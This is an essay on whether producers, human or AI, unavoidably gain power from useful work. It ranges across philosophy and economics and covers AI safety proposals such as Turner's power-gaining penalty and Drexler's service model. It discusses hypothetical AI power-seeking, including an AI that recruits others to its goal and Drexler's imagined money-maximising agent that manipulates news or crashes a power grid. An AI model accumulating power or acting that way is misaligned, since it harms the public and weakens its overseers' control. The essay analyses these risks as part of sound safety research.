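# Skill, reputation and earnings: whether producers must gain from creating value for others, and whether an AI could avoid it

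## What producers take away from their work, and why it matters for AI

People and firms that do useful work for others usually earn money, learn something and gain a good reputation. Some of these gains seem to belong to the work itself, while others reach the worker only because of a law, a contract or a record. The difference has started to matter for AI, because AI systems now do a good deal of valuable work and some researchers want them to do it without becoming more powerful. Here, a producer is whoever does the work, whether a person, a firm or an AI system, and the principal is the person or body the producer acts for.

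### One job, four gains

Suppose a dairy hires a freelance engineer because one of its pumps keeps shaking its bolts loose. She spends two weeks at the plant, finds that the pipes resonate at the pump's running speed, and fixes the problem by moving two brackets. She leaves with a fee, a reference from the plant manager, and the phone number of the woman who runs maintenance at the dairy's six other sites. She has also learned to measure vibration with a cheap sensor.

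So she has gained money, standing, a contact and a skill. Standing means what other people believe about her ability and reliability, and how they treat her as a result. All four raise her power, if power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Daniel Filan defined power in almost those words in 2021 on AXRP, his podcast about AI risk, when he interviewed Alex Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University who studied the range of goals AI systems could achieve. Turner's intuition was that abilities tend to rise and fall together. If an agent might want to do either of two things, dying prevents both, and suddenly becoming faster probably helps with both.

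The engineer's gains fit that picture to different degrees. Money fits best, since it helps with nearly anything she might do next, from renting a workshop to taking three months off. The vibration technique is narrower. It makes her quicker at fixing the next shaking pump but wouldn't help her open a restaurant. The reference can influence people who have never met her. A factory owner can skip some checks and may accept a higher quote, but only as far as he trusts the plant manager's word. The contact gives her access to what the woman in maintenance knows and controls, but only while that woman keeps her job and answers the phone.

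A retained gain is an increase in power that the producer still has when the task is over. During the two weeks, the engineer had a site pass, the authority to stop a production line and an account with the dairy's parts supplier. These gave her power she did not have before, but they do not count as retained gains because she gave them all back on the last day. The part of the fee she spent on petrol and the sensor does not count either. Her retained earnings are the part she keeps and can use later. A job can also leave a producer worse off. If the bolts come loose again in March, her standing with the dairy will be lower than if she had never gone there.

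An intrinsic gain follows from doing the work, whatever the surrounding rules. An institutional gain reaches the producer only because law, contract, custom or record-keeping assigns it to her. We can tell them apart by keeping the work the same and changing the rules. If the same engineer were on the dairy's payroll, she would receive no separate fee, only the salary she would have drawn anyway. If she worked under a consultancy's name and a clause barred her from mentioning the client, she would lose the reference too. She would still know how to use the sensor in either case, so that skill is an intrinsic gain.

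The contact is harder to classify. The job required her to talk to the head of maintenance, so making the contact looks intrinsic to the work, but a clause against approaching the client's staff would make the phone number nearly useless to her. Her standing also seems only partly intrinsic. The plant manager watched her work and will form his own opinion of it, but the factory owner two towns away will learn of it only if somebody connects her name with the repair.

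### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

The claim that producers must gain from creating value can mean at least three things, and arguments about it go wrong when someone proves one and treats that as proof of another.

A gain may be part of the work itself. An engineer who finds out why a pump shakes must, at that moment, know why it shakes. No contract can prevent this, because if she never learned the cause, she would not have done the diagnosis. This is the strongest sense in which a producer must gain from the work, but it covers only what she knows at the moment of discovery. She need not remember the cause a year later or gain any general skill with sensors.

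The work may instead always cause the gain. After two weeks of measuring vibration, the engineer will be quicker next time whether or not she or the dairy wants it, because people can't choose to forget what they have learned. (Factories show a similar effect called the learning curve, in which unit cost falls as total output grows.) But this holds for people because of how brains work, and a single producer that did the job and came out unchanged would show that it isn't true of producers in general.

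Or the principal may be able to remove the gain, but get less output as a result. If the dairy insisted that the engineer work anonymously, she would have less reason to care whether the bolts hold in March, and she might want a larger fee to make up for the lost reference. If it forbade her to take any notes home, then when the second pump started to shake, it would have to pay her to rediscover half of what she once knew. Either rule may leave the dairy with less for its money. The loss will vary, and it is evidently tolerable in publishing, where ghostwriters are hired all the time.

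Each meaning needs different evidence. Examining definitions can settle whether a gain is part of the work. One well-documented exception is enough to disprove the claim that the work always causes a gain. Showing that removing the gain reduces output requires comparing the same work with and without it, and the result for pumps may not hold for novels. Much of the claim's appeal comes from human cases, where the engineer's understanding of the pump, her memory of it and her usefulness on the next job are hard to separate because they all depend on the same brain. With an AI they can be separated, at least in principle, since a system might work out the fault and lose every trace of it when the session closes.

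### A penalty for gaining power

The reason to want an AI to go without these gains is that its goals may be wrong. A system with a slightly wrong goal can do little harm if it has little power, but more power makes nearly every kind of harm easier. Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), asked in *Reframing Impact*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, whether most agents best achieve their goals by seeking power, and how designers might remove the incentive to do so. He proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), where "attainable utility" means how well an agent could achieve a given goal if it started pursuing it from its current situation.

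Designers reward the AI for its task and subtract a penalty for changes in its own power. Turner explained on AXRP that they begin with a partial goal, such as crossing a room or making widgets, that leaves out breakages and other people. The penalty depends on how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. In Turner's first experiments, those other goals were random. In one experiment, the agent could either shove a box into a corner, where it would stay for good, or take a slightly longer path around it. The designers didn't have to mention the box in the penalty. The penalty favoured the detour because shoving the box would have changed what the agent could do later.

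That experiment concerns the loss of abilities, whereas producers gain them. Turner discussed gaining power in "Attainable Utility Preservation: Concepts", a post in the same series published by the end of February 2020, judging by the date of a later instalment. He asked readers to set aside the formulas and think of power in its everyday sense. In his example, an AI is told to make paperclips without gaining power. Turner ruled out the AI building lots of factories or copying itself. He also ruled out its doing nothing, since it still earns its reward from paperclips. He hoped it would make a narrow improvement in the efficiency of paperclip production.

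The evidence that such a penalty works comes from small artificial worlds. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that agents behaved conservatively and preserved options in toy gridworlds and in complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. These environments are reasonable tests of whether an agent avoids wrecking things, but poor tests of what a worker gains, because they have no customers, wages or job references. Filan similarly remarked in the interview that an agent in a gridworld cannot build massive computers that do its bidding.

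### The solar cell

Steve, a reader of the "Concepts" post, imagined programming an AI to invent a better solar cell. The AI starts by reading a textbook and learns materials science. "Is that a disallowed AU increase?" he asked, alluding to the saying that knowledge is power. Turner answered that it depends on how much power the AI gains from reading compared with other plans, and that the AI prefers plans that gain no unnecessary power. He added that in his own illustration, the well-behaved AI reads a beginner's book on paperclips and then makes a few more paperclips.

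AUP therefore allows learning. The AI weighs the penalty against its reward, and some knowledge is worth the penalty. In effect, Turner accepted that a task may require some gain in power and meant the penalty for any gain beyond that. This seems right for a beginner's book on paperclips, but it gets harder with more ambitious tasks. If every plan for a better solar cell requires materials science, comparing plans cannot exclude that knowledge, and an AI that has invented the cell will know a great deal that is useful for other purposes. Turner also addressed how much power a plan brings, but not how long the AI keeps it. An AI that reads the textbook and forgets it on delivery gains power during the task but keeps none afterward.

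A second reader extended the example. A great new solar cell would make the AI's owner richer and more powerful at the expense of other people, and this reader understood AUP to forbid that. Such a ban might be good in itself, but it would give people a reason to build AIs without the penalty. The reader added that, on the positive side, AIs under AUP might be quite competitive at making open-source things. Turner replied that the idealised version "doesn't directly penalize gaining power for the user", and that whether the AI has an indirect incentive in that direction depends on the details of the idealisation.

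Turner largely agreed with the objection about competition. Penalties of this kind have a steep "alignment tax", the performance a developer gives up for safety, and he thought idealised AUP agents would not be competitive at many tasks. He expected them to be competitive at work of limited scope, such as putting apples on plates, construction and perhaps answering questions. By the time of the AXRP interview, he was less hopeful about the larger ambition. He expected that if many firms each decided how much impact to allow their AI, at least one would allow too much.

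His worry also applies to any rule that keeps an AI from gaining skill, money or standing. Competitors have a reason to drop such a rule if it reduces output, but not if the AI works just as well without the gain. It therefore matters in practice whether removing these gains reduces output, not only whether the work always causes them.

### Power used for a principal and power kept

Turner's reply about the owner depends on the distinction between what a producer keeps and what belongs to the client. The site pass and the authority to stop the line were the dairy's power, which the engineer used on its behalf, and the pump that now runs properly is the dairy's gain. The engineer keeps only the fee, the reference, the contact and the technique. An AI agent with a client's passwords and budget is in the same position. It may be able to do a lot during the job, including a lot of damage, but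 it keeps none of that power once the client revokes its access. If a producer does keep some power from every job, even a small amount each time may not be harmless, because it can have a lot after ten thousand jobs.

AUP looks at the producer's side of this division. Filan asked Turner why it measures the robot's abilities and not the person's, since when a robot breaks a vase, the loss seems to fall on the person who wanted it on the table. Turner said this was largely because the robot's abilities are easier to specify, as it is hard to quantify everything a human could do. He thought the two sets of abilities are somewhat related as long as the human can still correct the robot, but they don't match perfectly. For example, a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner. In paid work, the owner's gains and the AI's may not match at all. The owner of the solar cell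 might grow rich while the AI gains nothing, or the AI might gain new expertise from a project that lost the owner money.

The power a producer keeps can also include other people's willingness to help. Another reader of the "Concepts" post asked what would stop an AI from getting someone else to maximise paperclips while keeping its own power constant. Turner replied that such a plan increases the AI's ability to have paperclips made, and so incurs the penalty. By the same reasoning, the engineer's contact is part of her power even though the contact owes her nothing, and a grateful owner would be part of an AI's power if inclined to do what it asked.

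Suppose the shaking pump goes to an AI instead. It reads up on resonance, finds the fault and tells the plant manager which brackets to move. It keeps no memory after the job, so it loses the technique. The dairy pays the company that runs the AI, and the AI itself receives nothing. Nobody attaches a name to its work, so the manager has nobody in particular to recommend and the head of maintenance has nobody to call. The AI seems to have kept nothing on the engineer's list, and the pump runs as well as it would have if she had fixed it. It is still unclear whether such an AI really keeps nothing, and whether it could do as well on the second pump, and the hundredth, without what the engineer would have brought from the first.

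## The view that the gains come with the work

It is natural to think that anyone who fixed the dairy's pump must have gained something from the work. Several philosophers and economists have based arguments on this idea or a similar one. They did not all have the same kind of gain in mind, and an argument about skill may not apply to money.

### A worker who owns nothing

If the gains come with the work, even a worker under the worst possible rules should get them. G. W. F. Hegel described such a worker in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), also translated as *The Phenomenology of Spirit*. The worker is a bondsman whose master enjoys everything the bondsman makes.

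Hegel began from the idea that a person becomes fully conscious of himself only when somebody else acknowledges him. Two people who both want this acknowledgement fight, and each risks his life to show that he is more than a living body. If one dies, the survivor has nobody to acknowledge him, so the fight can produce acknowledgement only if both live and one gives in. The one who gives in has learned that his life matters to him, and he becomes the other's bondsman. The master then has the bondsman work on materials that resist him, and enjoys the result. Hegel counted this work as the master's action, much as we say that a company fixed our boiler when one of its plumbers did.

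The master wanted another person to acknowledge him, but the only one who does is a man he regards as beneath him. Hegel called this recognition "one-sided and unequal". The master now relies on a dependant for his belief that he is independent. Readers often take this to mean practical dependence, as when a master forgets how to cook because someone else always does it. Hegel was writing mainly about how the master sees himself, but practical dependence follows easily from the same arrangement.

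The bondsman does better than the master, whose satisfaction ends when he has used the thing up. The bondsman has to hold back his own desires and work on the thing, and the shape he gives it lasts. He recognises himself in that shape. He discovers that he has a mind of his own through work that seemed to carry out only somebody else's ideas.

Hegel thought the bondsman needed mortal fear and the discipline of service, as well as the work, to reach this self-understanding. Someone who shaped things without ever having felt that fear would acquire only "a piece of cleverness", with mastery over a limited range. Hegel meant this dismissively, but it is a fair description of a skill, and on his account a worker can have it without gaining self-understanding. Self-understanding is harder to count as power than skill is, because the bondsman may know himself much better than before and still be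 unable to leave the estate.

Hegel was describing how self-consciousness must develop, and he offered no evidence about actual servants. He also started with a being that is already conscious of itself, so his conclusion does not extend to a producer that isn't. His argument supports the fairly modest claim that a master can take the product, the pay and the credit, and the person who did the work may still be more capable than before.

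### Improvement as a by-product

Economists reached a similar view while trying to explain growth and differences in income between countries. In the 1950s and early 1960s, Robert Solow and others showed that the growth of machinery and other capital could not by itself explain two centuries of rising output, or why some countries were so much richer than others. They attributed the rest to technological progress, which they modelled as simply rising with time, as Geanakoplos recounts in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*. Kenneth Arrow, in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962, reprinted 1971), called such trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance". They also gave governments no way to speed up progress, because they treated it as depending only on time.

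Arrow concluded from theories of learning that learning is the product of experience. Kumar explains the reasoning in *Learning by Doing Model*, a lecture note on Arrow's paper. People learn only by trying to solve a problem, so they learn only while they are doing something, and production is one of the things they do. The people in a factory that makes more goods should therefore learn more about making them, even if the factory has no research department.

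Jovanovic (1995) made the same point by distinguishing invention, which economists trace to research and development, from improvement, which they trace to experience. Improvement and output are joint products, like wool and mutton from sheep. Jovanovic thought the gains on any single process probably have a ceiling, so they cannot keep an economy growing for ever, but in some activities they have reached several hundred per cent. Solow's book *Learning from 'Learning by Doing'* also treats them as two processes, one of continuous improvement that comes from production and one of distinct innovations.

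The comparison with wool supports the view, because the farmer can't easily raise the one without the other. It also exposes a gap, because the shepherd who looks after the sheep doesn't usually own the wool. In Arrow's model, according to Kumar, new machines contain all the knowledge that experience has built up by the time they are made, and later learning can't improve existing machines. The model therefore uses total past investment as its measure of experience. The people who ran the old machines may have generated the knowledge, but whoever buys the new ones can use it. Arrow gives good reason to think that production creates knowledge, but less reason to think that the producer ends up with it.

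A more familiar objection is that a lot of work is dull. Someone who folds the same cardboard box eight hours a day seems to learn very little after the first week, though her work is still useful. This suggests that skill doesn't grow with every hour of useful work.

Arrow recognized this. He held that people learn by solving new problems, and that repeating much the same problem brings smaller and smaller returns. To keep improving, workers need problems that keep changing. This answers the objection but gives up part of the claim, because the gain now depends on the work containing new problems, and a useful job may not contain any.

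One of Arrow's own examples shows that workers can keep improving at the same task even though repetition brings diminishing returns. The aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright reported in 1936 that the labour needed for the Nth airframe was proportional to N^(−1/3), so each doubling of output cut the hours per plane by about a fifth. The second plane needed about a fifth less labour than the first, but after the hundredth, it took another hundred planes to achieve the same percentage reduction.

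The engineer's work probably follows the same pattern. She learned about resonance from her first shaking pump, and by the tenth she may have learned to check the brackets first. She may learn nothing from the hundredth pump of the same model, although the dairy that owns it will value the repair just as much. So the claim that every producer gains skill from creating value already looks doubtful for people, unless we count gains too small to matter.

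### Who pays for a skill, and who keeps it

Gary Becker, an economist at Columbia University, looked at the worker's side of this more closely than Arrow did. In *Investment in Human Capital* (1962), he complained that theories of the firm almost always ignored how work affects the people doing it. Apprentices learn new skills on the job, hospital interns improve the skills they learned in medical school, and both become more productive.

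Unlike Arrow, Becker assumed that workers can become more productive only at a cost, because otherwise there would be no limit to the demand for training. An apprentice uses time, materials and a teacher's attention that could have gone into making things today. Arrow treated learning as a by-product of production, whereas Becker treated it as partly competing with production. Each description fits some jobs. The engineer learned her technique while making a diagnosis the dairy needed anyway, but an apprentice joiner spoils a good deal of wood while learning.

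Becker distinguished general training from specific training. General training is useful to many employers. A machinist trained by the army can work for a steel firm or an aircraft maker, and a doctor who interned at one hospital can practise at another. Specific training, such as learning how a particular company is organised, raises a worker's productivity more at the firm that provides it than anywhere else. Becker also listed the training of astronauts and fighter pilots, which has little use outside the military.

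His argument about general training starts from competition. Once a worker has a skill that many firms can use, they will bid for her, and her wage rises by as much as her output does. The firm that trained her gets no return, so it won't pay for the training. The trainee will, because she expects the higher wage later. She pays by accepting less in the meantime:

W = MP − C

Here W is her wage during training, MP is the value of what she could have produced if she had not been training, and C is the full cost of the training, including the output she gives up. If she could have produced £600 worth of work a week and the training costs £150 a week, her wage is £450 a week.

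The armed forces did not follow this rule. They paid much of the cost of training pilots and mechanics, then offered them less than civilian firms did. Recruits were easy to find, but the more useful their training was in civilian life, the less likely they were to re-enlist. Becker reported that well over 90 per cent of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces.

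With specific training, it looks at first as if the firm should pay for everything, since no sensible worker would pay for a skill that other employers don't want. But the firm loses its investment if she quits. It can make that less likely by paying her more than she could get elsewhere, which gives her part of the return. The job then attracts too many applicants, so the firm also passes on part of the cost. If a stands for the share of the return that the firm collects, the wage during training becomes:

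W = MP − (1 − a)C

General training is the case where a is zero. The trainee's share of the cost always equals her share of the return, so if the firm collects two thirds of the return in the example above, she bears £50 of the cost and earns £550 a week.

Later economists have questioned Becker's conclusion about who pays for general training. *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (2002) argues that an employer that can provide specific training also has a reason to invest in general training. The worker gains the skill even if the employer pays for it.

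Becker's distinction matters for power as well as pay. The engineer's vibration technique is general, so she can use it in any plant with a pump. During the same two weeks, she presumably also learned which of the dairy's valves stick and which foreman to ask about them. This specific knowledge adds very little to the range of things she can do, although it might raise what the dairy would offer to have her back.

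A skill also isn't necessarily a net gain. In Becker's full equilibrium, the total return on training equals its total cost. The trainee keeps the skill, but she or her employer has paid for it, and over her lifetime she may be no better off than if she had spent those hours producing.

A remark Becker made about property supports the view most directly. A firm that invents a process needs a patent, or secrecy, to stop its competitors from copying it. Rights in a skill, he wrote, are "automatically vested", because nobody can use the skill without the permission of the person who has it. So skills, unlike inventions, do not seem to need a property right created by law.

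That is nearly right, but other passages in Becker's paper show that the law still matters. A long-term contract that bound a worker to one firm would turn all her training into specific training, because she couldn't use it elsewhere. Becker noted that such contracts were rare in the United States, largely because the courts regarded them as a form of involuntary servitude. An isolated company town can have a similar effect without a contract, since no other employer is there to bid for her. So having the skill is an intrinsic gain, but the freedom to sell it to the highest bidder depends on courts and competition. Becker did think that any contract could fix only the hours and not the quality of the work, so an unhappy worker could do the job badly until her employer let her go.

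Oliver Hart and John Moore took up this power to withhold effort in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (1994). Human capital is "inalienable" in that its owner cannot hand it over to anyone else. They considered an entrepreneur who needs money from an investor but cannot bind herself to stay with the project. Suppose a baker borrows to open a shop that is worth £100,000 with her in it and £60,000 without her. If she owes £90,000, she can threaten to leave, and the investor would do better to settle for £70,000 than to take over a shop worth £60,000. An investor who expects this will lend her less. Hart and Moore concluded that the possibility of an entrepreneur quitting limits how much she can owe at any date.

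The baker's skill therefore gives her more bargaining power once the shop is running, because the investor needs her there. But it also limits how much she can borrow, because she cannot pledge it as she could an oven, and a baker with no savings may never open the shop. The skill can lose value too, and *A Theory of Liquidity and Risk Management* (Bolton, Wang and Yang, 2014) extends the model to cover risky human capital.

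Becker, Hart and Moore show how a skill can lead to money, but only through a labour market or a loan. In their arguments, the worker keeps the skill because it is part of her, and she earns from it when somebody agrees to pay.

### Title to the product

The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke made the argument that applies most directly to earnings. He claimed that labour itself gives a person title to what it produces. If he is right, a producer's claim to the proceeds does not depend on an employer's generosity or a particular statute, because she already owned the product and so owns the money from selling it.

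The claim fits best when someone makes a whole thing from materials that nobody else owns. It fits the engineer less well, because she moved two brackets on a pump and the dairy owned all of it, so she can hardly claim a share of the pump. The natural way to extend the idea is to say that her work was hers to sell, and that she received the fee for it. Her earnings then come with the work in the sense that she had a right to them before anyone wrote the rate into a contract.

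Having a right to be paid doesn't guarantee payment. Taken at face value, Locke's principle gives Hegel's bondsman a title to whatever he makes, yet the master consumes it. The bondsman keeps his skill whether or not anyone respects his rights, but his earnings depend on others respecting them. Arrow and Becker described how work affects people and output, whereas Locke made a claim about what people are owed, which could be correct even if most producers received nothing. Those who trace earnings to institutions also question whether a title can exist before there are rules of property.

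### Contacts and standing

None of these arguments was chiefly about contacts, but Becker quoted a passage from the economist Alfred Marshall that comes close. Marshall described the head clerk of a business, who has an "acquaintance with men and things". In some cases the clerk could sell the use of it to a rival firm at a high price. In others it is worthless outside his current firm, so his departure might cost the firm several times his salary, while he would struggle to earn half that salary anywhere else. Contacts, like skills, can therefore be general or specific. The clerk gains them because his job brings him into contact with people, which a job done alone would not do.

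The claim that work also brings standing needs a further premise, that other people see who did the work. Hegel's bondsman may have become an excellent cook, but cooking alone will not give him standing, because the household counts the dinner as the master's and the master does not acknowledge him as an equal.

Becker treated knowledge of a worker's ability as something that firms have to pay for. Firms know little about the people they hire, so they test them, move them between departments and see how they perform. He noted that what a firm learns is a specific investment if the firm can keep it from other employers. A worker may therefore have an excellent reputation with one firm but be unknown to others.

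## The view that institutions decide who gains

On the view that institutions decide who gains, a producer gets most of her rewards because of rules that people made, and under other rules those rewards would have gone to somebody else. For example, a firm can stop its best workers' reputations from spreading by keeping quiet about them, because no rule obliges it to tell anyone. Philosophers have argued for this view most fully in the case of property, in response to Locke.

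### Property as a convention

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume divided the goods people have into three kinds. Nobody can take away the satisfactions of our minds. Someone can rob us of the advantages of our bodies, but he gets no use from them. For example, breaking a violinist's hand doesn't make the attacker a better violinist. Possessions are different, because they can pass from one person to another without any loss, and there are never enough of them to meet everyone's wants.

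Hume thought people could stop fighting over possessions only by adopting a convention that each of them will leave the others to enjoy what they have. They follow it without having promised to, just as two men in a rowing boat pull together because each sees that it suits him as long as the other does the same. The convention develops slowly, as languages did, while people find out what happens when they break it. Until it exists, a person can hold a thing but cannot own it, because Hume defines property as goods "whose constant possession is establish'd by the laws of society".

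Hume pointed out that the convention lapses where people have no use for it. Close friends share things without keeping accounts, and nobody owns the air, though it is more valuable than most things people own. In a later essay, *Of Justice*, he argued that usefulness to the public is the only origin of justice. If he was right, producers own what they make wherever that arrangement is useful, and a society could adopt a better arrangement without violating anyone's natural right to property.

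Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* that every man owns his own person, and therefore his labour and whatever he mixes it with. Hume replied, without naming him, in a footnote to *Of the rules, which determine property*, the next section of the *Treatise*. He made three objections. First, we sometimes acquire things without joining any labour to them, as when we come to possess a meadow by grazing cattle on it. Second, the argument is needlessly indirect because it relies on accession, the legal rule that the owner of one thing gets whatever is closely attached to it, as the owner of a garden gets the fruit. Third, our labour alters things, and we can be said to join it to them only figuratively.

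The point about accession is the strongest objection, although Hume made little of it. He counted accession among the rules that societies adopt once they have property, so an argument that relies on it can't explain how anyone came to own things before there were rules. The point about figures of speech is easier to answer, since a follower of Locke can drop talk of mixing and say that the engineer improved the pump and so deserves something for it. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether she deserves a share of the pump, a day's wages or the price of two brackets, and people need a rule to settle that.

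Hume did accept that effort affects how we feel about ownership. A man who has chased a hare to exhaustion thinks it unjust if someone else rushes in and takes it, but he doesn't object if a quicker person picks the apple he was reaching for. Such feelings may explain why so many societies let workers keep at least part of what they make, but they don't settle harder cases. Hume retold a story about two Greek colonies that each sent a messenger to claim an abandoned city. The slower runner, seeing that he would lose, threw his spear and stuck it in the gate before his rival arrived. Hume thought nobody could say which colony owned the city, because the answer depended on the imagination, which had no fixed standard.

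A convention can evidently give everything a worker makes to someone who did none of the work. Even Locke, in his chapter *Of Property*, treated the turf his servant had cut as his own. If the servant had sold his labour, the master's title depends on a contract as well as on the digging. Hume mentioned a harsher case when he listed things that people commonly regard as theirs by accession: the fruit of their gardens, the young of their cattle and the work of their slaves.

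### Income before tax

Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel applied a similar argument to wages in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002). They argued that tax is one of the rules that determine what an employee owns in the first place. On their view, she makes a natural mistake if she thinks that the pre-tax figure on her payslip is hers and that the government then takes some of it.

*The Myth of Pretax Income*, a review of the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, sets out their reasoning in steps. Pretax income must mean the income people would have if there were no taxes. Without taxes there would be no government, and in the resulting anarchy nobody would have any income. So pretax income is either zero or nonexistent, and nobody can be entitled to it. People can be entitled only to what a legitimate system would leave them after tax.

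Suppose the dairy paid the engineer £4,000. Her fee depended on courts that would have made the dairy pay, on a currency, and on whatever law stops an unqualified rival from calling himself an engineer and charging half as much. If any of these had been different, the fee would probably have been different too. Her work would have been the same, so we can't predict her fee from the work alone.

People can have some income without a government. They trade in places where the state has collapsed, and a woman who grows potatoes there has potatoes for as long as she can guard them. But Murphy and Nagel could rely on the weaker claim that, without a government, nobody would have the income they have now. Their argument is also compatible with effort mattering. Government may be necessary for the engineer's £4,000, but so was her diagnosis, and a fair system might well reward people for diagnoses.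 The argument does rule out treating the £4,000 as a record of what she owned before any rules applied.

Libertarians have found this alarming. A reviewer in the *Mises Review* took it to mean that people own only what the laws say they own, and called it a fallacy. On that view, a government that passed a law giving itself everything left-handed people earn might claim to have taken nothing from them. Murphy (2005), in *Book symposium*, held that we should judge a whole system of economic and legal institutions by how well it secures values such as liberty and equality. Left-handed workers could therefore object that the system treats them as inferiors, but not that it took something they had owned before there was a system.

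Like Locke's claim, this dispute is about what people are owed, and the two sides hardly differ about what producers actually receive. A producer's pay depends on other people honouring or enforcing her claim to it. That seems very hard to deny, and it is the only part of the institutional view needed to answer whether she must end up with more money than she started with.

### When the product becomes someone else's capital

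Some rules may leave a producer weaker than before. Karl Marx described such a case in *Estranged Labour*, one of his 1844 manuscripts. For the sake of argument, he accepted the economists' premises, including private property, competition and the separation of workers from the owners of capital and land. From these he concluded that the worker's misery grows with the power of his production.

Marx's reasoning depends on who owns the product. The worker gets a wage, and the employer gets the goods and can use the proceeds to buy more machinery. Competition concentrates this capital among fewer owners, and the worker has to go to them for his next job. Marx wrote that the more objects the worker produces, the fewer he can possess and the more he falls under the sway of his own product. Work itself becomes something he can get only with great effort and irregular interruptions.

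A producer can gain money and still lose power on balance, because power depends partly on what other people can refuse you. A weaver might add £50 a week to the value of the yarn, earn £20 and save £1, while the mill's owner puts £20 a week into new looms. After a hundred weeks she would have saved £100, and he would have £2,000 worth of new looms, some of which may need fewer weavers. She would have more money than when she started, but she would probably be weaker in an argument about wages, because the owner could do without her more easily than she could do without him.

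Marx made a stronger claim, that the worker becomes poorer the more wealth he produces. This was a poor prediction about wages, since workers in industrial countries became much richer over the following century and a half. His claim about relative power is harder to dismiss, but it also depends on the rules he started from. If the weavers had owned the mill together, they could have used the money from their cloth to buy their own looms.

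Marx also thought that the worker's inner world grows poorer as he puts more of himself into things he does not own. Hegel wrote nearly the opposite about the bondsman, who discovers a mind of his own in the things he shapes for his master. Both may be right about some workers. But Marx's claim is about what work means to the worker, and a weaver who feels nothing for the cloth can still become faster at weaving. Her employer owns the cloth and may own the pattern, but he cannot take her speed for himself.

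### Playing chess for sweets

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre drew a distinction in *After Virtue* (1981) that helps explain why skill is different. He imagined a child who plays chess because an adult gives him sweets for it. While the child wants only the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. Later he may come to care about playing well, and then he defeats only himself if he cheats.

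The sweets in MacIntyre's chess example are an external good. For adults, external goods include money, status and prestige, which "accidents of social circumstance" attach to chess and other practices, and there is always some other way to get them. The internal goods of chess can be had only by playing chess or something very like it. *Missing the point?* (2026), a post on a University of Edinburgh blog, gives as examples a certain tactical awareness and a particular strategic imagination, both skills or close to it. MacIntyre's other example was portrait painting, whose internal goods include excellent portraits and the good of living a painter's life.

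This suggests a view between the two sides, that producers gain skill by doing the work but gain standing and earnings through social arrangements that could have been different. Hume's three kinds of goods also suggest this, since skill belongs with the advantages of mind and body, which need no convention to protect them because nobody can steal them. This view also fits the engineer, who under other rules could lose her fee and her reference but not her skill with the sensor.

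MacIntyre's claim that an internal good can be had only by engaging in a practice doesn't imply that everyone who engages in it gets the good. Many people play chess for decades without developing strategic imagination. So MacIntyre doesn't support the claim that every producer gains skill. He was also interested in what makes a practice worth doing, and the goods he had in mind may add little to anyone's power, since tactical awareness at chess, for example, helps mostly with chess.

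Institutions also affect how much skill people gain. Hume observed that a person who has to supply all his own needs never becomes good at any one art, and that the division of labour increases our ability. If the dairy sent a different engineer to each shaking pump, ten people would learn a little and nobody would become an expert. The dairy can decide how much each engineer learns by how it assigns the work, but it can't take an engineer's skill away or give it to another by changing a contract.

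The view explains money better than reputation, because the plant manager would have formed an opinion of the engineer under almost any rules. But most of what she can gain from a reputation comes from strangers, and whether they hear of her depends on references, professional registers and confidentiality clauses. It is therefore fair to say that reputation also depends mainly on institutions.

### AI as a service

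K. Eric Drexler described an AI version of this arrangement in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. People who worried about advanced AI had often pictured a single agent that learns from its own experience, exists continuously and pursues goals in the world. Drexler thought they had carried these features over from biology without noticing. An animal has to keep itself alive and learn for itself, but developers can start software when they need it and copy into it what other software has learned.

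In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, AI systems perform tasks for clients, including developing new services. His favourite example was a translation system, which takes in one string of words and puts out another. It might use deep knowledge of history or chemistry to get the words right, but it has no goal beyond translating the current sentence.

Drexler used this to limit an argument known as instrumental convergence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2014. Bostrom argued that agents with a wide range of final goals have reason to preserve themselves, improve their own minds and acquire resources, because these things help with nearly any goal. Drexler replied that the argument applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system that has to finish a translation quickly and cheaply would waste effort by gathering resources for later, so developers who select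 for efficiency will tend to remove this behavior.

He also distinguished competence from learning. If a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories, we would still recognise her intelligence while she solved our problem. AI developers commonly separate the two by releasing a version that stays fixed while it works and training its replacement elsewhere.

The training still has to draw on experience, which Drexler said would come from many systems in use at once. A company that makes self-driving cars, for example, can collect data from the whole fleet, train a better driver centrally, test it and send it out as an update. With a thousand cars on the road, the company gathers a given amount of experience in a thousandth of the time one car would need, and the training cost per car is a thousandth as much. He thought cars that learned only from their own trips could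 not compete.

If he was right, the developer can take the learning away from the individual worker and get better work as a result. That bears on whether gains are unavoidable in practice, meaning that removing them reduces output. But the argument comes from one industry, which suits pooling because junctions are much alike from town to town. Pooling would help less with something that only one worker needs to know, such as which of the dairy's valves stick.

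Drexler's model also undermines the halfway view. A company can copy a trained model's skill by downloading a file, and the copy works as well as the original. Hume classed skill among the goods that are useless to a thief, which is true of a violinist's skill but not of software's. Somebody's rules therefore have to settle who may use the software's skill. MacIntyre's distinction may still describe how a system first acquired the skill, but we can no longer use it to work out who will end up with it.

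Drexler conceded that one system can both learn and act, although it need not. He found it plausible that human-like learning from human-like experience is essential to general intelligence, and he thought such learning brought its own risks. He mentioned XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships with people and keeping conversations going as long as possible. He thought it did this very well, and it was still learning.

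He also admitted there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Interacting services might amount to an agent without anyone having planned it, and people might deliberately build systems with open-ended goals. He imagined one with internet access and instructions to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet against a company's shares, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to bring the price down. He expected someone to build general agents unless others actively prevented it.

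Drexler made a good case that producers that accumulate nothing can do much useful work, but a weaker case that developers will stick to such producers. He had imagined more specialised systems, whereas one large language model can now translate, write programs and hold a conversation. This changes the argument about accumulation less than it might seem to, because a general model can also take one job at a time and keep nothing between jobs.

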